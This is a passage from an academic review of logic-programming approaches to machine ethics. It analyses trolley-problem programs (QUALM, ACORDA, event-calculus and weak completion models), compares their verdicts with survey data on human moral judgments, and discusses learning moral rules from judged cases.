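Moral updating lets an agent change its rules on command. Saptawijaya and Pereira write that the robot adopts the utilitarian rule to improve its chances of survival, but in the program the user turns the rule on, and nothing connects that aim to the switch. A similar command would turn on a cruel rule if the program contained one, because QUALM doesn't check who gives the command or why. QUALM also treats moral and factual rules alike. For example, the rules about pushing the cart are off during the foggy part of the story, and the same mechanism turns them on when the cart becomes relevant.

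The agent in the fog changes its verdict because it learns that the side track loops, but its moral rule stays the same. An agent would have a reason to revise the rule itself only if it had grounds to think the rule was wrong or incomplete.

Pereira and Saptawijaya propose some steps in this direction. One is to let a user assert a counterfactual as true and use it to amend a rule. Their example has a rule that a lamp is on if its switch is on. Someone adds that if the bulb had been faulty, the lamp would not have been on, and the rule acquires a condition that the bulb works. They also suggest expressing moral exceptions as counterfactuals, such as that lying to save an innocent person from a murderer would not have been wrong:

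```
lying_wrong(H) ← lying(H), not make_not(lying_wrong(H)).
make_not(lying_wrong(H)) ← save_from_murderer(H,I), innocent(I).
```

The first line makes it wrong for H to lie unless something blocks that conclusion. The second blocks it if H saves an innocent person, I, from a murderer. This is better than a switch that turns the rule off without giving a reason, because the exception applies only when its reason holds. As printed, though, the exception is too broad, because the second line doesn't require the lie itself to save I. Someone who drags a stranger away from a murderer would then be excused for any lie. Naming the lie and requiring that it bring about the rescue would correct this.

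Saptawijaya and Pereira give a similar exception for the princess story, under which killing the spider would not have been wrong if a noble knight had done it. This exception has the form of a reason, but it is hard to see why anyone, including the spider, should accept it. The system would apply it in the same way as the exception for saving an innocent person.

They also suggest that an agent could search for changes to its past actions that would have prevented a wrong. In plot 2, if killing a human counts as the wrong, not fighting the ninja would have prevented it. The robot could then find fault with its own decision without waiting for the princess to object. But it would already need to know that killing a human was wrong, which doesn't follow from its utilitarian rule. Someone would have to supply this judgment, as a rule or as examples from which the robot could learn one.

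## How closely the programs match human judgments

Pereira and Saptawijaya's 2009 article reports that the programs' decisions match what most people say. It takes the target verdicts from *Universal moral grammar* and lists them as "permissible" or "impermissible", without percentages. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), by Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and colleagues, gives percentages for four of the six cases.

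### Four cases on a website

The data come from the Moral Sense Test, a Harvard website. Between September 2003 and January 2004, about 5,000 visitors each read three dilemmas and a control question, and said whether the action in each was "morally permissible". To stop one dilemma from influencing the next, Hauser and colleagues calculated the percentages only from the first scenario each person saw. That left 2,646 people for Bystander and Footbridge, and 2,612 for Loop Track and Man-in-front.

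| Case | Target verdict in 2009 | Judged it permissible | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | Permissible | 89% | 87–91% |
| Footbridge | Impermissible | 11% | 9–13% |
| Loop Track | Impermissible | 56% | 53–59% |
| Man-in-front | Permissible | 72% | 69–74% |

The website's wording is close to that of the 2009 article, with two important differences. In the website's version of Bystander, a passenger called Denise turns the train from on board, whereas in the article Hank stands beside the track. The website's text for Loop Track doesn't mention a loop. It says the switch turns the train "temporarily" onto a side track, so a reader might not realise that the train could come back and hit the five from behind. Kamm's argument for triple effect depends on that second threat.

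The visitors came from 120 countries, but they had chosen to take part, the test was in English, and about 84% of those who judged Bystander or Footbridge were from the United States. According to FORRT's *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, the Many Labs 2 project repeated the study in 2018 and found an effect in the same direction but about half as large (a standardised difference of 1.35, compared with 2.50 in the original).

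Hauser and colleagues used easy control questions to screen respondents. In one, a driver can turn his train away from five workers onto an empty side track. They excluded the 2.7% of respondents who accepted a death that could be avoided without harming anyone. The 2009 program for Bystander, as printed, would also fail the empty-track question, because it rejects throwing the switch when the side track is empty.

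### Loop Track and the majority

More than half of the respondents thought it was permissible for Ned to throw the switch in Loop Track, and the whole confidence interval is above 50%. But the double-effect programs forbid it.

In *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics*, Saptawijaya and Pereira again aim to match most people's judgments, citing Hauser and colleagues as evidence. But their double-effect verdict on Loop Track is the minority view in that study. In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, they quote the 56% majority and suggest that triple effect may justify that majority's judgment.

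Triple effect gives the majority answer in all four cases, but it permits the action in both Loop Track and Man-in-front, so it doesn't explain why approval differed between them. Hauser and colleagues wrote the two cases to differ only in whether hitting the man is a means of saving the five or a side effect, and approval was 16 percentage points higher when it was a side effect. Double effect explains why approval was higher in Man-in-front, but it gives the wrong majority answer for Loop Track.

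Four majority judgments are also easy to reproduce. A program whose only moral rule was "don't shove anyone" would give the same four answers as triple effect. Those answers agree with an average of 76.5% of individual judgments across the cases, compared with 73.5% for double effect.

Drop Man, which isn't one of the four cases, would distinguish triple effect from the rule about shoving, because a switch drops the man and nobody pushes him. Most studies of similar cases find that people still tend to reject using the man's body without a push, although the results vary. This favours a rule about using people over one about shoving them.

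### What a yes-or-no verdict leaves out

The doctrine of double effect gives Footbridge and Loop Track the same verdict, but their approval rates are 11% and 56%, a gap of 45 points. It also gives Bystander and Man-in-front the same verdict, and their rates are 17 points apart. Both gaps are larger than the 16-point gap the doctrine explains, between Loop Track and Man-in-front. Some of this may come from the wording, since Hauser and colleagues designed the cases for comparison only within each pair. Even so, a program that can return only two verdicts cannot show how much approval differs between cases with the same verdict.

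The percentages don't show that most people follow double effect, either. Only 44% judged Loop Track impermissible, as double effect requires. If the people who saw different cases were otherwise alike, at most 44% can agree with double effect on all four cases.

The true share is probably much lower. When the same people judged Loop Track and Man-in-front in one session, only 5.8% answered them differently. Hauser and colleagues think people gave matching answers because the two stories look so similar. They therefore contacted people who had seen only one of the cases and had given the answer that double effect predicts, and asked them to judge the other case, on average 20 weeks after the first. Of the 207 who replied, 33% again gave the answer that double effect predicts.

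The programs have nothing like this order effect. ACORDA judges each case from that case's facts and rules. In QUALM, a stored answer can speed up the next answer but shouldn't change it.

Groups of people differ as well. Hauser and colleagues tested 16 groups by age, gender, religion, education and exposure to moral philosophy, and every group approved of the action more often in Man-in-front than in Loop Track. The level of approval varied more:

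| Group | Loop Track | Man-in-front | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 49% | 68% | 19 |
| Women | 61% | 75% | 14 |
| People in their twenties | 48% | 73% | 25 |
| People in their forties | 57% | 66% | 9 |
| People in their sixties | 61% | 75% | 14 |
| Had studied moral philosophy | 53% | 78% | 25 |
| Had not studied moral philosophy | 57% | 70% | 13 |

A program that followed the narrow majority of men would forbid throwing the switch in Loop Track, while one that followed the majority of women would permit it. The larger gap among people who had studied moral philosophy may mean that some had learned the distinction. Hauser and colleagues found no such effect among people who judged both cases in one session, but hardly any of them distinguished the cases.

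Culture also affects the level of approval. Researchers have put three trolley cases to 70,000 people in 42 countries. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Bystander, less so in Loop Track and least in Footbridge, but the level of approval varied considerably between countries. A program that only ranked the cases could therefore match human judgments in every country, but one that gives yes-or-no answers needs a cutoff, and the right cutoff for Loop Track may depend on the country.

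Physical force affects moral judgments separately from intention. In *The role of conscious reasoning and intuition in moral judgment*, Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006) investigated three principles: that harm is worse if it comes from an action instead of an omission, is a means instead of a side effect, or involves physical contact with the victim. Each participant rated the harmful acts or omissions in 30 test scenarios on a scale, which can detect differences that a yes-or-no question misses.

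A 2022 study by Bence Bago and colleagues examined how intention and physical force affect moral judgments in 45 countries. Force made harm less acceptable in every broad cultural group they examined. In Western countries, its effect also depended on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, but the evidence for this was inconclusive elsewhere.

The trolley programs have no rule about force. Adding one for Footbridge would be simple but would not change the verdict, because the doctrine of double effect already makes the shove impermissible and the programs have no verdict worse than impermissible.

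Other experiments show that people generally consider sacrificing one person to save several acceptable in cases like Bystander, but not required. People also reject sacrifices that save no more people than they kill. The programs give the same result when the numbers are equal, but their preference for fewer deaths leaves throwing the switch as the only choice in Bystander.

People also judge agents by what they believed. In cases from a 2007 study by Liane Young and colleagues, Grace gives a friend a substance that is either sugar or poison. People tended to condemn her if she mistook sugar for poison, and to excuse her if she mistook poison for sugar. A program containing only a ban on killing and a statement of what the substance really was would reverse both judgments. Like the foggy version of Loop, it would need separate statements for what the agent believes and what is true.

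### A model that gives degrees

In 2015, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published a model that predicts how strongly people think an outcome was intended and how permissible they find an action, in standard and new trolley cases. The model represents a decision as an influence diagram, a network that connects an agent's options to their outcomes and to how much the agent values those outcomes.

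The 2015 model infers what an agent intended by comparing the chosen action with an alternative and working out which outcomes made the difference to the choice. Two people who throw the same switch can therefore have different intentions. In principle, the model could take account of Hank's grudge against John if an observer had evidence of it. QUALM's test for double effect instead checks whether the five would have survived without the harm.

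An observer usually can't be certain what someone else wants, so the model represents intention by degree. Researchers can therefore compare its predictions with the spread of people's answers as well as with the majority answer.

Pereira and Saptawijaya's group already has some of what such a model needs, since a trolley program could output a probability of intention, as P-log does in the jury example. But comparing the program with human judgments would require estimating its probabilities from one set of people's answers, instead of inventing them, and testing them on another set.

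### Constraints as intuition and preferences as deliberation

Saptawijaya and Pereira also interpret parts of their programs psychologically using the dual-process model, citing *Our multi-system moral psychology* (Cushman, Young and Greene, 2010). On their reading, a fast, automatic system produces the intuition against using harm as a means, while a slower, controlled system supports saving as many people as possible.

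The researchers compare the programs' integrity constraints to intuitive prohibitions, and their a posteriori preferences to deliberation about the greater good. They also compare tabling to a quick reaction, because the system looks up a decision without working it out again.

The researchers treat preferences as deliberation because ACORDA has to compute the consequences of each option before it can compare them. But ACORDA also has to compute consequences to apply the constraint against intentional killing, because that constraint applies to the ending of a scenario. The preferences start from the same kind of ending and mostly add a comparison between scenarios.

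The constraint better matches the psychological account of Hauser and colleagues, who propose that people unconsciously analyse the causes and intentions behind an action before judging it. On this account, however, much of the program's causal reasoning is also intuitive, so the distinction between constraints and preferences doesn't correspond to the one between intuition and deliberation.

In the dual-process model, intuition and deliberation can favour different answers, and either may prevail. The programs also lack this competition, since in ACORDA the constraint always determines the answer. They can't represent the 11% who accept the shove as people whose deliberation overcame their intuition, or represent someone who finds the choice difficult.

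Tabling is a poor match for intuition and more like habit, because QUALM has to work out an answer before it can store it. Tabling therefore doesn't help with its first response to a new problem. Hauser and colleagues used artificial dilemmas partly to ensure that people had no experience of them, yet according to the dual-process model, people have quick intuitions about such cases.

A stored decision is also consistent with the reasoning that produced it, so it can't conflict with deliberation as an intuition can. Saptawijaya and Pereira connect this with a different view, in which emotion and reasoning about moral rules work together when people reject the shove. That view fits tabling better, although QUALM has no equivalent of emotion.

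Response times could test these comparisons. If the constraint represents an intuition and the preferences represent deliberation, people should reject the shove in Footbridge quickly and take longer to accept throwing the switch in Bystander. A distracting task should also slow the Bystander judgment more. If tabling represents intuition, people should answer faster when a new case includes a problem they have already solved, and their answer should stay the same. The 5.8% result already counts against the prediction that answers stay the same, because judging one case seems to have changed people's answers to the other.

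Saptawijaya and Pereira cite psychological research to support the comparisons but report no response times of their own. Psychologists have tested the dual-process model, with mixed results. In 2008, Joshua Greene and colleagues reported that searching for digits at the same time slowed people's judgments in favour of saving more people but not their judgments against doing so. In 2019, Bago and De Neys had people answer dilemmas under time pressure and mental load, then answer again after time to think. Most people whose final answer was to save more lives had given the same answer the first time. The preference for fewer deaths may therefore often be intuitive too, which would undermine the programs' division between constraints and preferences even if their verdicts were right.

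### Matching verdicts and matching the process

Two people can give the same verdict for different reasons. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* notes that people with antisocial traits, such as psychopathy, are more likely to accept sacrificial harm. One person might approve of throwing the switch because they care about the five people it saves, and another because the death of the man on the side track doesn't bother them. A program that classifies the action as permissible matches both people's verdicts, so the match can't show whose reasoning the program's resembles.

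Psychologists also disagree about what produces the usual pattern of verdicts. Cushman and Young (2011) suggest that many patterns in moral judgment come from nonmoral processes, especially how people attribute causes and intentions. If they are right, the usual pattern is mostly explained by how people decide whether a killing was a means. In the 2009 programs, the programmer makes this decision when writing the rules for `i_kill`.

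Another proposal is that people use a general decision process that favours the option with the highest value, and that cultures differ partly in how bad people think a wrong decision would be. Such a model could produce the same six verdicts without any rule about intentional killing.

Agreement with the target verdicts is weak evidence for the programs' rules, because Pereira and Saptawijaya knew the verdicts when they wrote the rules. Six yes-or-no answers allow 64 patterns, and a programmer who can choose the label for each ending could produce any of them. Double effect is more principled than an arbitrary set of labels, since one idea covers all six cases. But the match shows only that the programs can express this idea, not whether people reason with it.

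Besides the six original cases, the 2009 article includes variants of Footbridge and Loop Track with a rock. Pereira and Saptawijaya report that the programs also give the expected decisions in these variants. The article has no survey data for them, so the expected decisions are the ones the programmers themselves expected.

People's explanations provide another way to compare the processes. Hauser and colleagues examined how 597 people explained why they accepted turning the train but rejected shoving the man. They set aside 267 explanations that were blank or added assumptions to the story. Only 30% of the remaining 330 people gave a sufficient explanation, even though any factual difference between the cases would do. For Loop Track and Man-in-front, only three of 23 people gave one. Cushman and colleagues found that people generally appealed to the principles about action and physical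 contact when explaining their judgments, but not to the one about means and side effects.

A user can trace the programs' rejection of the shove to the ban on intentional killing and see which facts triggered the ban. This is useful in a tool for explaining moral rules, but a model of human moral judgment would also have to account for why people can't explain their own judgments.

People also fill gaps in a story with what they know about the world. Some assumed that a man's body can't stop a train, that the five would hear it coming and escape, or that the agent could sacrifice himself. The programs include such possibilities only if the programmer writes them in, as Han and colleagues did with the chance of escape in Bystander.

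In 2009, Pereira and Saptawijaya hoped that computational models would help cognitive scientists understand moral thinking and even extract the principles people normally apply. This would require predictions about cases for which nobody yet knows the human verdict. *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* lists as future work a formal system for moral argument and a link between individual reasoning and the evolution of norms in populations, but no experiments with people.

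The existing programs make some predictions that such experiments could test. In the 2009 program for Man-in-front, recording Jack as a heavy man on the side track reverses the verdict. In QUALM's test for Loop, adding a second heavy man behind the first also reverses the verdict. Researchers could give each version to a different group to avoid order effects, and see whether people's judgments differ in the same way.

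## Logic programs that derive causes and intentions from events

Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote a separate program for each trolley story. Other researchers have tried to describe trolleys, tracks and people in more general terms, so that a program can work out what an action leads to before it applies a moral rule.

### Kowalski's planning agent

Kowalski (2011), in *Motivations matter*, a chapter of his book *Computational Logic and Human Thinking*, treats the trolley problem as a problem for an agent that plans. The agent has maintenance goals, which are rules that create a new goal whenever some condition holds. It reasons backwards from the new goal to actions that would achieve it. In this model, as the lecture notes *Philosophy, Computing, and Artificial Intelligence* explain, a prohibition is a special kind of maintenance goal. It has the same form as an integrity constraint. A simplified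 agent for Footbridge, written in this style but not copied from Kowalski, could have four rules:

```
if a person is in danger then you save the person.
you save a person if you stop the trolley.
you stop the trolley if you throw a heavy object in front of it.
if you throw a person in front of the trolley then false.
```

The first rule creates the goal of saving the five. Reasoning backwards through the next two rules produces a plan to throw something heavy. The only heavy thing within reach is the man, so the plan is to throw him, and the last rule rejects it.

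For a new case, the programmer has to specify what achieves what and which actions are forbidden, and the agent works out the plan. The plan gives the agent something close to an intention, because it contains every step between the goal and the action. In Bystander, the death of the man on the side track isn't one of those steps, and the agent discovers it only by reasoning forwards from the action.

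Kowalski also argues that prohibitions are useful because an agent may lack the time or knowledge to compare all the relevant consequences of its options, and a constraint lets it avoid unacceptable actions without doing so. This is a good reason to have a rule of thumb, but a weaker reason to obey it in Footbridge, where the story specifies every consequence. Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, treat obligations as preferred ways of satisfying goals, which is closer to ACORDA's preferences.

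### The weak completion models

Steffen Hölldobler's group in Dresden took up the dilemmas because Pereira gave Hölldobler a copy of *Programming Machine Ethics* in 2017, according to *The Weak Completion Semantics* (2019). The group then offered a reading class on the book and asked the students to program ethical decision problems.

In *The Weak Completion Semantics and Equality*, Dietz Saldanha, Hölldobler and colleagues (2018) criticize the programs in the book for providing no general method for ethical dilemmas and for not belonging to a theory of how people reason. The group's own system, the weak completion semantics, is such a theory. It treats the rules for a statement as "if and only if", and each statement is true, false or unknown. A statement with no rules is unknown, whereas default negation would treat it as false. The group had already applied the theory to several reasoning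 tasks from psychology, including syllogisms, on which it did better than twelve other cognitive theories.

For the trolley cases, they added a way of representing actions. A state of the world is a collection of facts, and an action removes the facts it requires and adds its effects. The trolley has actions of its own: it runs downhill onto whichever track the switch selects, and it kills a person who is on that track. With two people on the main track instead of five, the Bystander program derives these results:

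| Hank's choice | What the trolley does | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Runs onto the main track and kills twice | 2 |
| Change the switch | Runs onto the side track and kills once | 1 |
| Change the switch, with nobody on the side track | Runs onto the side track | 0 |

A preference for fewer deaths favours changing the switch. The last row tests for double effect. The two people would also survive if the side track were empty, so the program permits the action. It reaches this result without a hand-written outcome such as `ni_kill(1)`.

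The Footbridge program derives much less. It represents a dead body as the immediate effect of throwing the man, and the programmers enter `intentional_direct_kill(throw)` as a fact. Dietz Saldanha and colleagues say this fact follows from the description of the action, because the death is a direct effect. But the death is direct only because they left out the trolley's approach and the collision.

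Suppose that throwing the man only put him on the track, and the trolley itself then killed him. His death would be an indirect effect, as it is in their version of Loop Track, where they conclude that triple effect permits changing the switch because the death is indirect. The same reasoning would permit throwing the man off the bridge.

Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022), in *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, object to other trolley programs that make killing someone a built-in effect of pulling a lever, because pulling the lever then resembles shooting him. They recommend that the agent's actions affect only the trolley's movement, and that the program derive the resulting deaths.

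Dietz Saldanha and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are hand-crafted. They would like their system to automatically handle cases from the Moral Machine, an online collection of dilemmas about self-driving cars. In *Human Reasoning, Computational Logic, and Ethical Decision Making* (2019), Deckert, Dietz Saldanha and colleagues propose a more general rule that an action is permissible if it does something good and nothing abnormal is known about it. A direct intentional killing would count as abnormal, but someone would still have to define "something good".

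### Footbridge as a sequence of events

Berreby and colleagues had already written a program in 2015 in which actions affect only positions on the track. It uses a version of the event calculus, a method that Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced in 1986. Events start and end fluents, which are facts that can change over time, and most fluents last until an event ends them. Berreby and colleagues add automatic events, which happen without anyone choosing them whenever their preconditions hold.

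One description of the world covers both Bystander and Footbridge. The train starts on section 0 of the main track, and the five are on section 4. There is one person on section 3 of the side track and another on the bridge. The agent can throw the switch or push the person on the bridge onto section 2 of the main track. Lightly edited, the rules that matter for the push are:

```
precondition(on(G, bridge), push(G, B)).
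effect(push(G, B), on(G, B)).

precondition(on(train, B), run(train, B)).
effect(run(train, main(N)), on(train, main(N+1))).

precondition(on(G, B), crash(G, B)).
precondition(on(train, B), crash(G, B)).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(alive(G))).
effect(crash(G, B), neg(on(train, B))).
priority(crash(G, B), run(train, B)).
```

G is a person or group, B is a section of track, and `neg` marks a fluent that the event ends. The last line makes the train crash rather than run on when both are possible. The rules contain no terms for rescue, intention or permissibility.

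If the agent pushes the man, the program derives this history:

| Time | Events | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent pushes the man, and the train runs | The man is on section 2 and the train on section 1 |
| 1 | The train runs | The train is on section 2 |
| 2 | The train crashes into the man | The man dies and the train stops |

The program then connects the act to the harm by treating a fluent as a consequence of the event that starts it, and an event as a consequence of the fluents it requires. The push puts the man on section 2, and the crash requires him to be there, so the crash is a consequence of the push.

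Connecting the harm to the goal is harder because the goal is for something not to happen, so Berreby and colleagues define a separate relation for prevention. One event prevents a second event if it removes something the second needs, either directly or earlier in the chain, while the second's remaining preconditions hold and the second never occurs. Here, the crash with the man ends the train's presence on section 2, from which it would have run to section 3 and then to section 4, where the five are. The crash with the man therefore prevents the crash with the five.

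Moral rules come in only at this point. The programmer declares which fluents are rights, in this case being alive, and an event that ends a right is undesirable. Both crashes are undesirable. The rule that applies to the push, without its time variables, is:

```
impermissible(A) ← occurs(A), consequence(A, E1), prevents(E1, E2),
    undesirable(E1), undesirable(E2).
```

A is the push, E1 is the crash with the man, and E2 is the crash with the five. The agent would use one harm to prevent another, so the push is impermissible. Three similar rules cover harms that lead to good events and actions that prevent good events.

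In Bystander, throwing the switch takes the train off the main track and so prevents the crash with the five people there. The crash on the side track happens later and prevents nothing, so the means rule doesn't apply. A separate rule for proportionality compares one death with five. If the programmer swaps the numbers of people on the two tracks, that rule forbids throwing the switch.

The published output for Bystander depends on a priority that the article doesn't print. At time 1, the train is on both tracks, because it makes its first move along the main track at the same moment as the agent throws the switch. It then continues only along the side track, which requires a priority between the two movements. With only the printed priority, the train would continue along both tracks and kill all six people.

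### Trying the event model on other cases

Berreby and colleagues don't model Loop Track in their article, but their rules need only one more line, which leads the side track back to the five:

```
effect(run(train, side(4)), on(train, main(4))).
```

The man on section 3 of the side track now stands between the train and the five. Hitting him prevents the train from hitting them, so the existing rule forbids throwing the switch, as the doctrine of double effect requires. Putting a second man behind him would change the verdict in QUALM but not here, because this rule depends on which event actually stopped the train.

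The program handles the Man-in-front case less well. If Jack is on section 3 of this loop and the rock is behind him, the program wrongly forbids throwing the switch. Under its rules, any crash with a person stops the train, however light the person is, so hitting Jack counts as the means of saving the five. To correct this, a programmer would have to add people's weight to the crash rules.

The crash rule also avoids the closeness problem by making one event both kill the man and stop the train. If a programmer split this event into a collision and a later death, the means rule would allow the push, because the death would not prevent anything and the collision would not end a right.

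These errors are in the description of crashes, though, so a programmer could correct them for every case that involves a train by changing that description once. In the 2009 programs, a programmer would have to correct each story's endings separately.

### The case against separate programs

Berreby and colleagues designed their model as an alternative to Pereira and Saptawijaya's. They object that each case needs its own program and that the same expression can fit different stories. The conditions `human(X), stopTrain(X), kill(N)` don't specify whether a killing is intentional, yet the Footbridge program derives that it is. They also warn that modelling similar cases separately can lead to inconsistencies. The mismatched labels in Loop Track and the triple-effect definition that permits the shove in Footbridge support this concern. Finally, they say that such programs can't make the assumptions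 of a moral theory explicit or generate new dilemmas to test it.

QUALM's counterfactual test gives Pereira and Saptawijaya a partial answer. In *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, the rules' arrows represent the direction of causation, which meets the objection that the programs have no account of causes. But each program's rules are still specific to one story. The Loop program, for example, contains `saved ← hit` but no general rules about trains from which this could be derived.

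Prospective logic programming doesn't require separate programs. Berreby and colleagues' model is itself a logic program that uses stable models, as ACORDA does, and they note that other logic programming tools could run it. A programmer could put the model's event rules underneath ACORDA's constraints and preferences. The criticism therefore applies to the trolley programs as Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote them, but not to the method.

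In the combination, abduction could also supply missing facts about the past, and updates could revise them. The 2015 event model can't do either, because it starts from a complete description of the situation and assesses one action at time 0.

### One description of events, several moral theories

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017), in *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles*, divide their logic program into four models. One describes events and another traces causes. A model of the Good assigns values to events, and a model of the Right uses these values and causes to determine which actions are permissible. A user can replace one model and keep the others. Berreby and colleagues program eight principles for the model of the Right, including double effect and act utilitarianism, which permits only the action with the best overall consequences.

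In one example, a doctor must choose among three experimental treatments, each for a group of 100 patients. Under one of them, Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die.

| | Alpha | Beta | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cured | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| Die | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Unchanged | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Double effect, if the good is helping people | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
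| Double effect, if the good is respect for the right to life | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Act utilitarianism, if the good is helping people | Forbids | Forbids | Permits |
| Act utilitarianism, if the good is respect for the right to life | Permits | Forbids | Forbids |

Double effect forbids Gamma because deaths lead to cures. The rule's only condition is that a bad event causes a good one, so unlike the 2009 rule, it would also cover the surgeon who kills one patient for his organs.

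The verdict on Alpha depends on the model of the Good. If good means helping people, Alpha scores 15 − 20 = −5. Under the right to life, every event that affects people without killing them is good, so the 65 unchanged patients also count in Alpha's favour and the score is 15 + 65 − 20 = 60. Crediting a treatment for patients it doesn't help is strange, but the modular design makes the source of the verdict easy to find.

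The programmer still does some of the causal reasoning. The program does not represent organs or operations. A single line gives the deaths under Gamma a positive effect on the same number of patients, so the programmer supplies the crucial link between harm and benefit and the program does not infer it. Berreby and colleagues criticise the trolley programs for the same reason.

The 2017 rules would also handle the trolley cases worse than the 2015 ones, because they don't include prevention. In Footbridge, hitting the man prevents a bad event but doesn't cause a good one, so the means rule doesn't apply. In Bystander, the program would count the death on the side track but not the five deaths avoided, so the rule that weighs benefits against harms would forbid the switch. A programmer could avoid this by adding an event for the rescue, but would then be writing part of the ending by hand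 again.

### Later work on causes

*Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) reintroduces prevention and distinguishes automatic events from people's choices. John causes harm if he harms Sam himself, but if he tells Pat where Sam is and Pat harms Sam, John only *enables* Pat's action. Removing a precondition of someone's choice *excludes* that choice. The model also treats an omission as an event, which occurs when an agent could have performed an action but didn't.

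Once the program has found a causal link, it can run alternative scenarios to check whether the outcome would have occurred if the agent had chosen otherwise and everyone else had acted the same, and whether anyone could still have avoided it. This separates causing a harm from making a difference to whether it happens. A driver who hits a jaywalker causes the injury even if the next car would certainly have hit him. Berreby and colleagues think that the inevitability of the injury reduces the driver's liability, but that a gang member who kills on orders can't excuse himself by saying that another member would have done it. The program can establish that both outcomes were unavoidable, but deciding how much that should excuse each person requires a moral judgment.

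Sarmiento and colleagues continue this work with a stricter definition of a cause. They point out that some programs find an action's effects by comparing the world before and after it. If a hitman shoots someone on the track before the trolley turns, such a program wrongly attributes the death to the person at the switch.

The main example that Sarmiento and colleagues use has two factories that discharge waste into a lake. Either discharge alone would make the water too polluted for a village's treatment plant. If both factories start at the same time, the village would have lost its water even without one of them, so by a simple counterfactual test neither factory is a cause. Sarmiento and colleagues instead use the NESS test of the legal scholar Richard Wright, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the result. By this test,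 both factories are causes. If one starts hours earlier and its waste has already cut off the water, only that factory is a cause. They prove that their logic program finds exactly the causes that fit their definition, for worlds in which time moves in steps and actions have deterministic results.

Other researchers have been relaxing such limits, in work more on causation than on ethics. Gelfond, Fandinno and Balai (2023), in *Embracing Background Knowledge in the Analysis of Actual Causality*, present a language for describing a story and the commonsense knowledge needed to find the causes of its events. *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains* (2024) deals with actions that can have more than one result, such as when a man on the track may or may not jump clear. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) covers worlds where some things, such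 as a trolley's speed, change continuously.

*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (2025) comes closest to addressing the question of means, because it extends its definition of cause to the causes of reaching a goal. It also suggests adapting the method to Golog, a language for programming robots. A moral program could use any of these definitions in place of its own causal rules, but someone would still have to specify which results are harms.

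### Harms and aims

In the event-based programs, the programmer chooses the events and their effects, the fluents that count as rights, and the weights of different people and values. The agent's aims are the hardest to supply. The 2015 program has no separate rule for intention, because Berreby and colleagues equate using an event as a means with intending it. Hank's grudge against John would therefore leave the verdict unchanged, as it does in Pereira and Saptawijaya's programs.

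The 2017 framework does have a predicate for aims, `aim(A, E)`, which the programmer fills in, but only the rule based on Kant uses it. Kant's principle forbids treating people merely as means, but the rule forbids any action that affects people in a way the agent doesn't aim for. It forbids all three treatments, since the doctor doesn't aim for the deaths. Applied to Bystander, it would forbid Hank from throwing the switch if he merely foresaw John's death, but permit it if he aimed to kill John.

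Both articles list explicit intentions as future work. A planning agent like Kowalski's could supply its own aims, because its program already contains the goal it reasons backwards from. Judging Hank, however, requires his goal, which can't be inferred from the trolley's movements.

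## Getting the programs from examples or from text

In every model so far, a person has written the facts of the story, the causal rules and the moral rules. In the Bystander program, `on_side(john)` is a fact, "throwing the switch turns the trolley" is a causal rule, and the ban on intentional killing is a moral rule. The event-based models reuse more of their causal rules, but someone still has to write them. Some researchers have tried to learn moral rules from cases that a person has already judged. Others use a language model to turn text into facts and rules that a solver can run.

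### Learning a rule from the six trolley cases

Inductive logic programming is a form of machine learning that produces a logic program. The user supplies background knowledge, positive examples that the learned rules should imply, and negative examples that they should not. The user also lists the statements that may appear in the rules, and the learner searches for rules that fit the examples.

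The six trolley cases make a small illustration, which does not come from the published work. Suppose someone has recorded these facts and labels:

| Case | What stops or slows the trolley | Does the agent's action put the man in its path? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | The man | Yes | Impermissible |
| Drop Man | The man | Yes | Impermissible |
| Loop Track | The man | No | Impermissible |
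| Collapse Bridge | The bridge | Yes | Permissible |
| Man-in-front | The rock | No | Permissible |
| Bystander | Nothing | No | Permissible |

A learner could begin with a rule that forbids every action, then add conditions until the rule no longer covers a permissible case. It would arrive at the double-effect rule:

```
impermissible ← human(X), stops(X).
```

Now change the label on Loop Track to "permissible", which was the majority view in Hauser and colleagues' survey. The rule covers one case too many, so the learner has to add a condition:

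```
impermissible ← human(X), stops(X), placed(X).
```

`placed(X)` means that the agent's action puts X in the trolley's path, so this is the triple-effect rule. Changing one label has therefore replaced one doctrine with the other. The rule needs all three conditions. Without `stops(X)`, it would forbid Collapse Bridge because the man falls onto the track with the bridge. Without `human(X)`, it would forbid the same case because of the bridge itself.

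The result also depends on which statements the learner may use. If it could use only statements about shoves, switches and numbers of deaths, no rule could separate Drop Man from Collapse Bridge, since both involve a switch and one death. Someone who adds `stops` so that the learner can separate them has already found the distinction that matters.

### Medical duties and a sales chatbot

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson built several early systems that learn from judged cases. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) reviews them. JEREMY (2004) had a single principle, that the right action is the one with the greatest net pleasure. To answer critics of that principle, the Andersons built W.D., which has several duties that can outweigh one another, as in the ethics of W. D. Ross. MedEthEx (2005) gives advice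 on medical dilemmas, and EthEl (2008) reminds elderly patients to take their medication. GenEth (2014) extends the approach to other areas in which machines act autonomously.

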